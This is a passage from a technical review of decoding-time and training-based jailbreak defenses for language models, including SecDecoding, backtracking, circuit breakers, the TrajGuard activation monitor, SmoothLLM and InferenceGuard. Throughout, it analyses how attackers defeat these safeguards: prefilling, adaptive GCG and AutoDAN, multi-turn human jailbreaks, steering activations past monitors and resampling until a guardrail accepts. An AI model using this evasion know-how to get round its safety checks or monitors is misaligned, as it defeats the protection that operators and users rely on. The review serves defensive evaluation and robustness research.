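Here *t* is the token's position in the answer, and *d*ₜ measures how much the small models differ on a list of "safety tokens", mostly words used in refusals. A difference of 0.1 gives an αₜ of 6.3 at the first token but only 2.3 at token 21. When αₜ falls almost to zero, the defense switches off.

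In the toy vocabulary, *Sure* has a logit of 1.2 and *Sorry* has 0.9. Suppose the fine-tuning lowered the small model's logit for *Sure* by 0.2 and raised its logit for *Sorry* by 0.2. At a strength of 6.3, the large model's logits become −0.06 and 2.16. The probability of *Sorry* rises from .33 to .77, and that of *Sure* falls from .44 to .08.

The method reduced the average attack success rate over seven attacks from 68 to 1 percent on Qwen2-7B, from 88 to 8 percent on the uncensored Qwen2-72B, and from 90 to 12 percent on the uncensored Llama3-70B. It worked less well against DAN, a collection of jailbreaks shared online, which still succeeded 28 to 44 percent of the time depending on the model. The paper also gives results for GPT-3.5, but four of the five rows repeat the Qwen2-7B figures, which looks like a copying mistake.

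The attacks were again stored prompts. The team made most of them for Qwen2-7B and reused them on the 72B model, and took some of the Llama prompts from other people's collections. The judging is also weak. It looks for refusal phrases in answers cut off after 32 tokens, and many of those phrases are on the defense's list of safety tokens. A low ASR therefore shows that SecDecoding produces refusal words, as it is built to do, but is weaker evidence of what the model would have written next.

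An informed attacker would look at *d*ₜ, because it measures how much the small models disagree rather than how dangerous the prompt is. A prompt that fools both of them gives a weak signal, and Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the defense depends on the small models recognizing the threat. The signal is also weak if both small models would refuse with similar confidence, even if the large model is about to comply. This suggests that a very safe small model could be a bad choice for the ordinary half of the pair. In both cases, the defense would apply little correction for the attacker to overcome.

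### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding: refusing late

To correct the weakness that prefilling exposes, Wang, Zhu and Cheng start from a training method that Qi and colleagues had tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Qi's team wrote 256 examples in which an answer is harmful for up to 100 tokens and then turns into a refusal. After training on these examples, the ASR for a 20-token prefill fell from 56 to 3 percent. The training helped less against GCG, whose ASR fell from 36.5 to 18.4 percent.

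Retraining a large model this way can make it worse at other things. Wang, Zhu and Cheng report that it lowered Llama3.1-8B's score on the GSM8K math problems from 81.8 to 10.3 percent. They therefore train only a small model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, and use it to influence the large one. To keep generation fast, they use an existing technique called speculative sampling. The small model drafts three tokens, and the large model checks them all at once instead of producing them one by one.

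The defense also uses the drafts to detect danger. After every seven tokens, it calculates the match ratio, the share of those tokens that the small model drafted and the combined system accepted. The ratio is usually high on harmless requests, but it drops if the large model complies while the small one drafts a refusal. For example, three matches out of seven give a ratio of 0.43, below the initial threshold of 0.6.

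The method then uses the ratio to decide how to combine the models. While the ratio is high, it mostly chooses from tokens that both models rank highly, much as SafeDecoding does, and falls back on the large model's list if the small model's list omits the large model's top choices. When the ratio is low, it chooses from the top ten tokens of either model and gives the small model more weight. The answer can then include a refusal even if the large model gives it a very low probability.

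The defense worked well against prefilling. With 20 harmful tokens already written, the ASR fell from 34 to 6 percent on Llama-2-7B and from 69 to 10 percent on Vicuna. Qi and colleagues reported a much higher undefended ASR of 56 percent for Llama-2-7B on the same dataset, perhaps because the two teams used different judges. False refusals on XSTest rose by less than one point. Llama-2-13B ran faster with the defense, but its math score fell from 32.3 to 26.5 percent.

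On ordinary jailbreaks of Vicuna, SafeDecoding did better than the new method. PAIR succeeded 4 percent of the time against SafeDecoding and 18 percent against the new method, while GCG succeeded 0 percent of the time against SafeDecoding and 10 percent against the new method. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suspect that TinyLlama and Vicuna write too differently to work well together.

The prefills were 10, 20 or 40 tokens long, all within the range TinyLlama was trained on. They test whether the large model benefits from the small model's training, which is what the paper aimed to show. The other attacks again used existing methods and templates, and no attack tried to keep the match ratio high. The answer to the third of the seven questions, whether the attack took account of the defense's own signal, is therefore no, as it was for SafeDecoding and SecDecoding.

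Such a test would be especially useful here because the defense becomes harder to trigger as an answer gets longer. Each time seven tokens pass without a change of mode, the threshold falls by 0.1. After 42 tokens without a change, it reaches zero, and even strong disagreement may no longer trigger the safer mode. The threshold falls by design, because the two models tend to agree more as an answer gets longer and because lowering it protects the quality of harmless answers. But this leaves the method poorly suited to an answer that starts harmlessly and becomes dangerous later, a case that none of its prefilling tests covers.

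## Stopping or undoing an answer midway

A defense can let the model write and step in at any point where the text becomes dangerous. In backtracking, the model marks its own draft as a mistake and starts again. Circuit-breaker training disrupts the model's internal states when it writes something harmful, so the answer usually turns into gibberish. An outside monitor such as TrajGuard doesn't change the model, but watches its activations and halts the answer.

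Backtracking and circuit breakers are part of the model's weights, so unlike an outside monitor, they are included when someone downloads the model. But anyone who runs a backtracking model on their own computer can read the draft it was supposed to discard.

### A model that discards its own draft

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B to produce a special reset token when an answer has started badly, and then to write a new one. The software that runs the model removes everything up to the token from the output, so the user receives only the second answer. The first draft stays in the model's context, which may help the model avoid the same mistake.

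The training has two stages. In the first, the team took requests that had both a safe and an unsafe answer, and cut off the unsafe answer at a point where a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, already labeled it unsafe. The model learned to continue from there with the reset token and the safe answer. This stage trains the model only to recover from the unsafe opening, not to write it.

The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable. In some pairs, the better answer had an unsafe opening, a reset and a safe ending, while the worse one was unsafe throughout. To discourage needless resets, other pairs had a better answer that was safe throughout and a worse one that reset after a safe opening and then gave an unsafe answer.

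Most of the benefit came from DPO. After the first stage alone, Llama reset on 0.2 percent of 1,033 harmful test requests. After both stages, it reset on 49.9 percent, and 1.5 percent of its final answers were unsafe. A Llama model trained on the same data without resets gave unsafe answers to 5.2 percent. For Gemma, backtracking reduced unsafe answers from 10.8 to 6.1 percent. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 6.68 to 7.12, while Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

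Many of the resets were probably unnecessary, because Llama discarded half its drafts with backtracking but answered only about one request in 20 unsafely without it. In one of the paper's examples, the model refuses, resets and refuses again. On these harmful requests, backtracking delayed the first visible word by about a second and cut usable text per second by 12 percent. The model rarely resets on ordinary requests. An operator can restore most of the speed and keep about the same safety by lowering the reset token's logit by 5, but lowering it by 20 doubles the rate of unsafe answers.

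As with the red flag token, all these results assume that the service holds back the draft until it is safe to show.

### Ten tries at the same request

The figures above come from greedy decoding. When Zhang and colleagues also sampled at temperature 1, the ordinary Llama model gave unsafe answers 14.4 percent of the time and the backtracking model 2.8 percent. They then drew ten answers per request and counted the request as a failure if any answer was unsafe. The ordinary model failed on 66 percent of requests and the backtracking model on 16 percent.

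If every request had the same 2.8 percent chance of an unsafe answer on each try, ten tries would produce at least one unsafe answer with probability

1 − (1 − 0.028)¹⁰ ≈ 25 percent.

The measured figure is lower because some requests are riskier than others. For example, suppose the model has a 13.3 percent chance of answering unsafely on 21 percent of the requests, and no chance on the rest. One try then gives 2.8 percent and ten tries give 16 percent, as in the experiment, but even a thousand tries would never get past 21 percent. The two figures also fit a case where every request has at least a small chance of an unsafe answer, and the rate would then keep climbing toward 100 percent with more tries. Drawing 50 or 100 answers per request would help tell these cases apart.

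An attacker who can press "try again" nine times gets past the defense on about one request in six, without writing a jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues consider this level of safety far below what users expect.

### A tailored attack that lost to a generic one

Zhang and colleagues designed an attack against their own defense, which is rare in papers that propose such defenses. Their attacker has the model's weights, knows about the reset token and can use up to an hour on a high-end graphics processor per request. The resulting prompt must work on a hosted copy of the model, and the attacker can't type the reset token or change its probability directly. The attack extends GCG and accounts for the defense's own signal. The researchers also tested the defense against GCG and AutoDAN as published, and against prefilling.

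| Model and attack | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, backtracking | Answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Llama, GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Llama, tailored attack | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama, AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Gemma, prefilling | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma, GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemma, tailored attack | 82.0% | 27.5% | 34.5% |
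| Gemma, AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 23.5% |

Backtracking helped against every attack. It worked especially well against prefilling, because a model that can reset at any point doesn't need its answer to begin safely. SafeDecoding couldn't stop prefilling at all. But on both models, AutoDAN, which isn't tailored to the defense, succeeded more often than the attack that was.

Attackers who know about the defense can also use AutoDAN, so their ASR is at least 37 percent on Llama and 60 percent on Gemma. The tailored attack's lower figures therefore understate what they can achieve. Their true ASR may be higher than these minimums, because different attacks may succeed on different requests. If GCG, AutoDAN and the tailored attack all ran on the same requests, their combined ASR on Llama could be between 37 and 74.5 percent.

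The tailored attack was also far from the strongest one possible. On Gemma it did no better than plain GCG, despite using about four times the usual computing time. The gap of 4.5 points is small enough to be chance in a test of 200 requests. Zhang and colleagues think that resets are hard to suppress because the model can produce one at any token. The search may also have worked badly, as it did for several teams that attacked their own image classifiers. The attack did work against models that had only the first stage of training and almost never reset, succeeding 74 percent of the time on Llama and 80 percent on Gemma.

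The reset rates are more informative. On Llama, the tailored attack cut resets from 69 percent of answers to 36.5 percent, so it did weaken the signal it targeted. But at least 42.5 percent of the answers under this attack contained neither a reset nor anything harmful. Apparently, suppressing the reset also kept the model from giving a harmful answer in these cases.

AutoDAN succeeded in a different way: the model often discarded its draft and then wrote another harmful answer. Llama reset in 84.5 percent of its answers to AutoDAN prompts, so only 15.5 percent had no reset. Since 37 percent of the final answers were harmful, at least 21.5 percent of all answers must have been harmful after a reset. The tailored attack couldn't target this weakness because it was designed on the assumption that everything after a reset is safe.

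Zhang and colleagues mention an easy fix for that weakness in a footnote, which is for the provider to show a fixed refusal after any reset instead of the model's second answer. AutoDAN's ASR on Llama would then be at most 15.5 percent. The fix would help less on Gemma, which reset so rarely under AutoDAN that at least 36.5 percent of the answers would still be harmful. The fix would also turn every reset on a harmless request into a refusal.

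Zhang and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN works well because its long prompts resemble handwritten jailbreaks and look nothing like the prompts in the training data. They conclude that none of their models is adequately robust. Their adaptive test is still more useful than 0% success rates for old attacks, because it led them to report which part of the defense failed to generalize.

### Deleting only the harmful part

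Throwing away the whole draft is wasteful if the model has written several pages of good code and one offensive comment. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) trained models to name the kind of violation and then give the number of tokens to delete. The software removes that many tokens from the end of the text, and the model continues from there. The service has to hold back only a small buffer of text.

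To make training examples, the team inserted harmful passages into good answers, so they knew how much to delete and how the answer should continue. They then used reinforcement learning, with a second model as critic. The critic gave +1 for a safe answer or a successful correction, −0.2 for a failed correction, −0.5 for deleting something harmless and −1 for leaving a violation in place.

"Middle filling", an attack that puts harmful text partway through an answer, succeeded against ordinary instruction-tuned models 68 to 81 percent of the time and against the final models 3 to 7 percent of the time. Models trained on the examples alone did about as well, at 3 to 6 percent, so reinforcement learning added little on this test. Middle filling is also close to what the models were trained on. The results show that they learned to delete inserted text, but are weaker evidence about how they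 handle a jailbreak that leads a model to write harmful text in its own words.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that there are endless possible jailbreaks, but that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write harmful text, whatever the prompt. If training makes those states unusable, the designers don't need to foresee the attack.

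They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy on two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and refusals. For each text, let *h* be the original model's activations at a chosen layer and *h*′ those of the copy in training. The training minimizes two quantities:

- on harmful text, max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)), the similarity in direction between the two sets of activations
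- on harmless text, ‖*h* − *h*′‖, the distance between them.

The cosine is 1 if the copy's activations point the same way as the original's and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the original's activations are (3, 4), though real ones have thousands of numbers. On harmful text, the penalty is high if the copy produces (4, 3), because the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and zero if it produces (−4, 3). On harmless text, even the small move from (3, 4) to (4, 3) carries a penalty of 1.41, so the copy learns to stay close to the original. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful-text penalty and gradually shifts until both penalties count equally.

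After this training, the later layers receive activations unlike those they normally use to produce such text, so the model tends to output gibberish rather than a refusal. No separate program checks the answer.

Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B already refused some harmful requests, so it was hard to make the harmful states appear in training. The team solved this by removing the request and keeping only the harmful answer.

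They tested the resulting models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, both with nine attacks and as plain requests. The average ASR fell from 76.7 to 9.8 percent on Mistral and from 38.1 to 3.8 percent on Llama, while scores for general helpfulness hardly changed. Protection that didn't depend on the attack seemed to generalize better. A version of Mistral adversarially trained against GCG did slightly better than circuit breakers on GCG itself, at 7.8 percent against 11.2, but its average ASR was 31.7 percent.

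With circuit breakers, Llama refused 6.2 percent of harmless requests from real users, up from 2.2 percent. XSTest's harmless questions were part of the training data, so a good score on them would have been weak evidence that the model answers other harmless questions.

The attacks were varied, and some required far more access to the model than a customer would have. One altered the model's activations directly. Another, the embedding attack, changed the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, as the continuous attacks on the red flag token did. But Zou and colleagues used existing attack methods and didn't design one around the circuit breakers.

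Their own analysis also suggests that the harmful states aren't quite as universal as the argument requires. When they trained on one category of harm and tested on another, the protection depended on how similar the categories were. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) offers a similar explanation for its few successes against circuit breakers. Its model generates large numbers of GCG-style strings, and with 200 strings per request it succeeded on 10 of 520 requests. The researchers suspect that unfamiliar strings produced internal states that the training had never covered. However, they had optimized their generator on the undefended model, so this was only a transfer attack.

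### From 10 percent to 100 percent

In the original results, the embedding attack worked only 15.7 percent of the time on Mistral and 9.6 percent on Llama, even though it has no limit on how far it can change the embeddings. This looked suspicious to people who knew the history of image classifiers. When an unlimited attack fails, that is a weaker warning sign for language models than for image classifiers, but it was still a good reason to check the result.

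In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found that the original attack was very sensitive to its settings. They changed how the search started and took its steps, without tuning either change, then collected 20 answers per request instead of one.

| Embedding attack | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better search | 57.2% | 51.7% |
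| Better search, 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

They used the original team's code and judge, and read some of the answers themselves. Among 20 answers per model that the judge had labeled successes, they found one mistake, and other answers to the same request were harmful. Among 20 labeled failures, they found three successes, so the judge's errors probably didn't inflate the result.

Customers of a hosted model can't carry out this attack, because they send text and the service converts it to numbers. Zou and colleagues had already called the access it requires "unrealistically strong", and Schwinn and Geisler agree that it matters mainly for models with public weights. Schwinn and Geisler's attack also succeeded every time against three ordinary models without circuit breakers. The result therefore doesn't show that circuit breakers are useless to a company that offers its model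 only through a chat interface.

Zou and colleagues included the embedding attack to represent the worst case, reasoning that a defense that survives it should survive weaker attackers too. That argument no longer holds, because their low figure for the embedding attack came from a poor search. Their low figure for GCG is also harder to trust, since GCG has to solve a similar problem with much less freedom. Only attacks made of real text could show what a customer can do. Nasr and colleagues later ran one with black-box access, which is covered in "What happened when informed attackers retested published defenses".

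### What people achieved in half an hour

In another retest, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues used human attackers. They worked at Scale AI, a company that employs experienced testers to attack models. The testers had only a chat window and a choice of three temperatures. They couldn't see the weights or probabilities or prefill the answer, but they could hold a conversation over many turns. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people tried each of 240 requests. An attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o classified it as one.

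The team also ran six automated attacks on the three defenses whose weights were public. All four defenses in the table protected versions of Llama-3-8B. Cygnet is a commercial model that combines circuit breakers with other methods, and its automated results come from Zou and colleagues.

| Defense | Best automated attack | Automated attacks combined | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
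| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Training to refuse late in an answer | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

People broke plain circuit breakers on 51.7 percent of requests, about six times the combined figure for the automated attacks. Their successful attempts took 14 minutes on average. The paper's summary gives a success rate above 70 percent, which holds for the other three defenses but not for plain circuit breakers.

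In the third row, trying all six automated attacks on each request broke 68.3 percent of the requests, while no single attack broke more than 35 percent.

The automated tests also ranked the defenses wrongly. Cygnet looked safer than plain circuit breakers under automated attack, but human attackers broke it more often. The two sets of figures for Cygnet may come from tests that gave the model different instructions, so Li and colleagues advise against comparing them directly. Even so, the absence of successful attacks in the original tests clearly didn't mean that the model was close to unbreakable.

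These testers had less access than GCG requires, but they learned how the defense behaved. In a survey afterwards, several said the circuit-breaker model started producing gibberish on certain subjects and couldn't recover within the same conversation, so they worked more slowly and carefully. One complained that a general question about what doctors do could trigger this. Watching how a defense reacts and adjusting to it is central to an adaptive attack, even if the attacker has never read the paper describing the defense.

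Li and colleagues warn that the human testers and the automated attacks worked under different rules. Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations, whereas about 92 percent of the successful human jailbreaks on these requests took more than one turn, which every chat service allows. Circuit breakers may well have stopped many attempts that would otherwise have worked, but Li and colleagues give no human success rate for the undefended model, so we can't work out how many from the 51.7 percent figure.

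### TrajGuard, a monitor that can halt the answer

Zou and colleagues also tried a simpler design, a small classifier trained to read the model's activations at each token and stop the answer if any looked harmful. On five tests, it reduced the average ASR on Llama from 32.6 to 6.8 percent, while circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1 percent. They noted that the attacker in these tests didn't know about the classifier, and that attackers can usually defeat such classifiers easily.

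TrajGuard is a more elaborate monitor of the same kind and needs no training of the model. Liu and colleagues based it on their finding that activations drift toward a malicious region during a harmful reply. They collected activations from eight layers for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions, then calculated the center and spread of each group. At every new token, TrajGuard measures how far the activations are from each center, adjusted for that group's spread. The risk score is the distance to the harmless center minus the distance to the malicious center, so it rises as the activations drift toward the malicious region.

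Single tokens are noisy, so the monitor averages the score over eight tokens and all eight layers, leaving out extreme values. It then updates a running score:

*p*ₜ = 0.2 × *r*ₜ + 0.8 × *p*ₜ₋₁,

where *r*ₜ is the new average and *p*ₜ₋₁ the previous running score. If the running score is at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the running score starts at zero, and every new average is 1. The running score goes .20, .36, .49, .59, .67, .74. It passes the threshold at the fourth token and triggers a pause at the sixth. The real threshold is set so that only 0.5 percent of scores on harmless text exceed it.

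During the pause, a language model classifies the request and partial answer together as safe or unsafe. If the result is unsafe, TrajGuard ends the answer. Otherwise the running score resets to zero and the answer continues. Without this second check, false refusals rose by 18.4 points, compared with 1.0 point for the full system. The check adds little computation because the monitor calls it only 6 times per 100 ordinary requests. TrajGuard as a whole added about 5 milliseconds per token.

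Liu and colleagues tested four models with twelve existing attacks. The attacks included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, ReNeLLM, DeepInception, requests in cipher or other languages, and several collections of prompts and templates. They report an average detection rate of 95 percent.

That figure matches 100 percent minus the average ASR with the defense on, so it includes attacks that would have failed anyway. On Llama-2-7B, for instance, one of the twelve attacks worked only 1 percent of the time without a defense. By the same measure, the undefended models would score about 35 percent. Average ASR across the four models fell from about 65 to 5 percent, so TrajGuard prevented roughly 92 percent of the successes, which is still a very good result against these attacks. For a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the text gives an ASR of 0.05 percent, but the table lists ASR as a fraction, so the correct figure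 is 5 percent.

The cipher attack was among the hardest to stop. Its ASR fell only from 16 to 10 percent on Llama-2-7B and from 20 to 14 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. By default, the protected model does the second check itself, so a prompt that misleads the model may also mislead the check, as *DoubtProbe* warns. When a separate safety model trained on examples of ciphers and DeepInception did the check instead, the cipher attack's ASR fell to 4 and 6 percent. Since the monitor was the same, it must have flagged some answers that the protected model then let through.

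The tests used short answers of at most 128 tokens. TrajGuard usually stopped an attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but it took about 86 on average for DeepInception, two-thirds of the limit. A user watching the text appear would already have read that much. The scoring may miss this kind of leak, because an attack counted as a success only if GPT-4o gave the answer the top harm score of 5, and an answer that breaks off midway may score lower. The tests also don't show what happens when a long answer becomes dangerous only late in the text.

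None of the twelve attacks tried to keep the risk score low or to influence the second check. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access could try to steer the activations away from the malicious region, and call this an open problem. Testing this wouldn't take many resources, because the target models have public weights and anyone can recompute the monitor's averages and distances from similar data. The running score also changes smoothly with the activations, so a tester could calculate useful gradients for everything up to the final yes-or-no decisions.

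## Defenses that come with a mathematical guarantee

A failed attack shows only that one attacker failed. A proof could rule out attacks that nobody has tried yet, but it would have to cover every attack that someone could make. Such proofs exist for image classifiers. Researchers have also proved guarantees for language models, but these cover much less.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can give any image classifier a provable guarantee. The defender runs the classifier on many copies of the image, each with random noise added to every pixel value, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

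In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the answer stays the same as long as the attacker moves the picture by less than a certain Euclidean distance, the certified radius:

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely labels under noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (.50 becomes 0 and .90 becomes 1.28). If σ is 0.25 and the probabilities are .90 and .10, the radius is 0.32.

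In the proof, the noisy versions of a picture form a cloud around it, and an attacker who moves the picture moves the cloud by the same distance. If that distance is small, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The network gives a noisy picture the same label whichever cloud it came from, so the leading label can lose only a limited share of the vote. At distance *r*, its probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *r*/σ). In the example, this bound is .68 at a distance of 0.2 and falls to .50 at 0.32, where another label could win.

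This argument holds however the attacker searches, even if the attacker knows the weights, the noise level and the whole procedure. Averaging gradients over many random draws, which defeated random resizing, can't find an adversarial example within the radius, because there is none. But the defender has to estimate *p*₁ by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1 percent chance that the certificate would be wrong.

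The main weakness is the small radius. If an attacker spread a distance of 0.32 evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each value would change by about 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, while the usual attack budget allows a change of 8. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed 49 percent accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption about suffixes

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to jailbreaks in *SmoothLLM*. They had found that altering 10 percent of the characters in the string GCG appends to a request reduced the ASR to below 1 percent for some kinds of random change.

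SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of the prompt, randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each, and gets an answer to every copy. A judge decides which answers are jailbroken, and the system returns a random answer from the majority. If most of the answers are harmful, the user gets one that the system has already classified as harmful. Returning the majority makes more sense if the judge only looks for refusals, because it would then label most answers to ordinary questions as jailbroken too, and the system has to return those.

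The certificate is a formula for the probability that the defense works. If α is the chance that one altered copy gets a harmless answer, then

P(defense works) = Σ C(*N*, *t*) α*ᵗ* (1 − α)*ᴺ*⁻*ᵗ*, summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*.

When α is 80 percent, five copies stop the attack 94 percent of the time and eleven stop it 99 percent of the time. But voting amplifies whichever result is more common. If the attacker finds a string that survives most changes and α falls to 30 percent, five copies stop the attack 16 percent of the time and eleven stop it only 8 percent of the time.

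The guarantee therefore depends on α. To calculate it, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string is "*k*-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least *k* characters of the string change and works otherwise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which restates the certificate, reports that prompts in attacks on Llama 2 average 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Changing 10 percent of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. About 99 percent of the copies are then harmless if five changes to the string are enough to break the attack, but almost none are if it takes 15.

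An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM would look for strings with a high *k*, and the certificate doesn't limit how high *k* can be. Robey and colleagues call the assumption a simplifying one and support it with measurements on existing GCG strings, which weren't optimized for robustness. With images, by contrast, the radius follows from the classifier's own votes, so the attacker can't influence it by choosing a cleverer attack. The assumption also fits fluent jailbreaks poorly, because a role-play scenario with a few typos is still easy to read.

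*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by letting a small fraction ε of the altered copies still succeed after *k* or more changes. If 99 percent of the copies have at least *k* changes and ε is 10 percent, α is at least 89 percent. The relaxed assumption describes real attack strings better, but someone still has to measure *k* and ε on known attacks, and a new attack could have different values. The paper also assumes that the attacker can't see the random draws or adjust the string while the system is voting, which is fair for a hosted service that draws new random changes for each request.

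Robey and colleagues report an experiment in which SmoothLLM resisted a version of GCG adapted to it. This result doesn't follow from the certificate.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) proposes erasing tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt and running a safety filter on every shortened version. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the filter flags a harmful request without a suffix, the system will also block that request with any suffix up to the maximum erased length, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system, and it doesn't depend on the attack being fragile.

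The paper compares this with smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the shortened versions. At best, smoothing can guarantee protection only against suffixes less than half as long as the maximum erased length, because one clean version isn't enough to win a vote. However, checking many versions creates more chances for a false alarm, so a filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless texts could block up to 21 percent of harmless prompts if it checks 21 versions of each. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who reword the request instead of adding a suffix.

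### A safety budget for every answer

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder can be safe "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, and presents a practical version called InferenceGuard. A journal published the work in 2026 as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*.

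InferenceGuard relies on a cost model, a separate network that has learned to score harmful text. Each answer starts with a safety budget of 10, and every token has a cost of zero or more. The decoder keeps track of the remaining budget *z* as an extra part of its state, which is the information it uses to choose what comes next:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = (*z*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / γ,

where *c*ₜ is the latest cost and γ is a discount factor. With γ at 1, this is plain subtraction. Costs of 4, 3 and 2 leave a budget of 1, while costs of 4, 3 and 5 leave −2.

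A common but much weaker alternative is to limit only the average cost. If 19 answers cost 5 each and one costs 100, the average is 9.75, so the system meets a limit of 10 even though one answer is far over it. InferenceGuard's theory instead gives an infinite penalty to any answer that uses up its budget. A decoder with any chance of writing such an answer has an infinite expected penalty, so a decoder with a finite expected penalty stays within budget with probability 1.

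The measured rates were lower for three of the four models.

| Model | Answers within budget |
|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 94.46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.45% |
| Vicuna-7B | 98.97% |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | 100% |

An earlier version of the paper gave 91.04 percent for Alpaca, which has had no safety training. Beaver has had a lot of it.

These results don't contradict the theorem, which is about the best possible decoder and assumes that its expected penalty is finite. Ji and colleagues ran a beam search, which samples 128 or 512 continuations of 32 tokens at a time and keeps the best quarter. When the cost model can score only finished answers, a small trained network called a critic predicts from the language model's internal states whether an unfinished answer will stay within budget. The critic can be wrong, and the search can miss a safe continuation. If only one continuation in 100 is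 safe, two rounds of 128 samples will contain none about 8 percent of the time, while two rounds of 512 will almost always contain at least one.

If the first round finds nothing safe, the program tries again and avoids the tokens that failed. After the second round, it continues with the candidates it has, even if none are safe. Safe Beam Search has the same flaw, and a fixed refusal would be a sensible fallback here too. This can't happen in the theory, which assumes an infinite penalty and a perfect search. The program uses a large finite penalty, which doesn't affect the choice when every candidate receives it.

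The 100 percent for Beaver has a different weakness because the same cost model guides the search and scores the results. An answer counts as safe if its total cost is 10 or less, even if a person would judge it harmful. Searching through hundreds of candidates also tends to find the cost model's mistakes. Suppose a jailbreak makes 99 of every 100 candidates harmful, and the cost model scores every safe candidate as safe but also 2 percent of the harmful ones. About two-thirds of the candidates scored as safe would then be harmful, yet a decoder that returned only those candidates would have a reported safety rate of 100 percent.

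In principle, the theorem applies to any prompt, including a jailbreak, as long as some way of answering stays within budget. But if an attacker can get the cost model to assign a low cost to a harmful answer, that answer can stay within budget too. Ji and colleagues tested ordinary prompts from a public safety dataset and left jailbreaks to future work, including whether their guarantees would still hold.

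### Checking an answer claim by claim

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines a decoder that can undo part of an answer with a statistical bound on its risk. The decoder works in short passages called claims. Once a claim reaches a minimum length, it ends when the model gives a high enough probability to a period, a line break or a similar token.

After each claim, a separate safety classifier, called a guardrail model, scores everything written so far. If the "safe" score doesn't exceed the highest harm score by a set margin, the decoder deletes the latest claim and writes another. With a margin of 0.5, it keeps a claim that scores .90 for safe and .05 for violence, but deletes one that scores .70 and .25. If it gets stuck, it adds noise to the model's stored internal states to produce more varied attempts, an idea Kang and colleagues took from SmoothLLM. The decoder took about 7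 seconds per answer, or under 5 when the guardrail reused its earlier calculations. Writing ten full answers and choosing the safest took over 40 seconds.

Kang and colleagues also present a theorem that, without the added noise, this decoder produces the same distribution of answers as a system that writes complete answers and discards the unsafe ones. This isn't true in general. Suppose the model starts its answers with one of two harmless openings, A or B, with equal probability. Every continuation of A is safe, but only one in ten continuations of B is. If the system discarded unsafe answers whole, about 9 percent of the remaining answers would start with B. The claim-by-claim decoder keeps the opening and rewrites only the continuation, so half its answers start with B.

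This could help an attacker whose jailbreak produces a compliant but harmless-looking opening, because the decoder keeps that opening and samples continuations until the guardrail accepts one. If the guardrail mistakenly accepts 2 percent of harmful claims, at least one of 50 attempts would get through 64 percent of the time, unless the added noise changes the course of the response first.

### A bound on the average prompt

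The risk bound relies on conformal analysis, a family of statistical methods that use a system's results on a calibration set to predict how it will perform on new cases. These methods assume that the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that shuffling them together would not change the statistics.

The operator runs the defended system on *N* calibration prompts and takes the average risk, *r̄*. The risk of an answer is 1 minus the guardrail's score for "safe". The bound then adds a margin for sampling error. It is the smaller of two standard limits, the first of which is the value *b* above *r̄* that satisfies

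*N* × [*r̄* ln(*r̄*/*b*) + (1 − *r̄*) ln((1 − *r̄*)/(1 − *b*))] = ln(1/δ),

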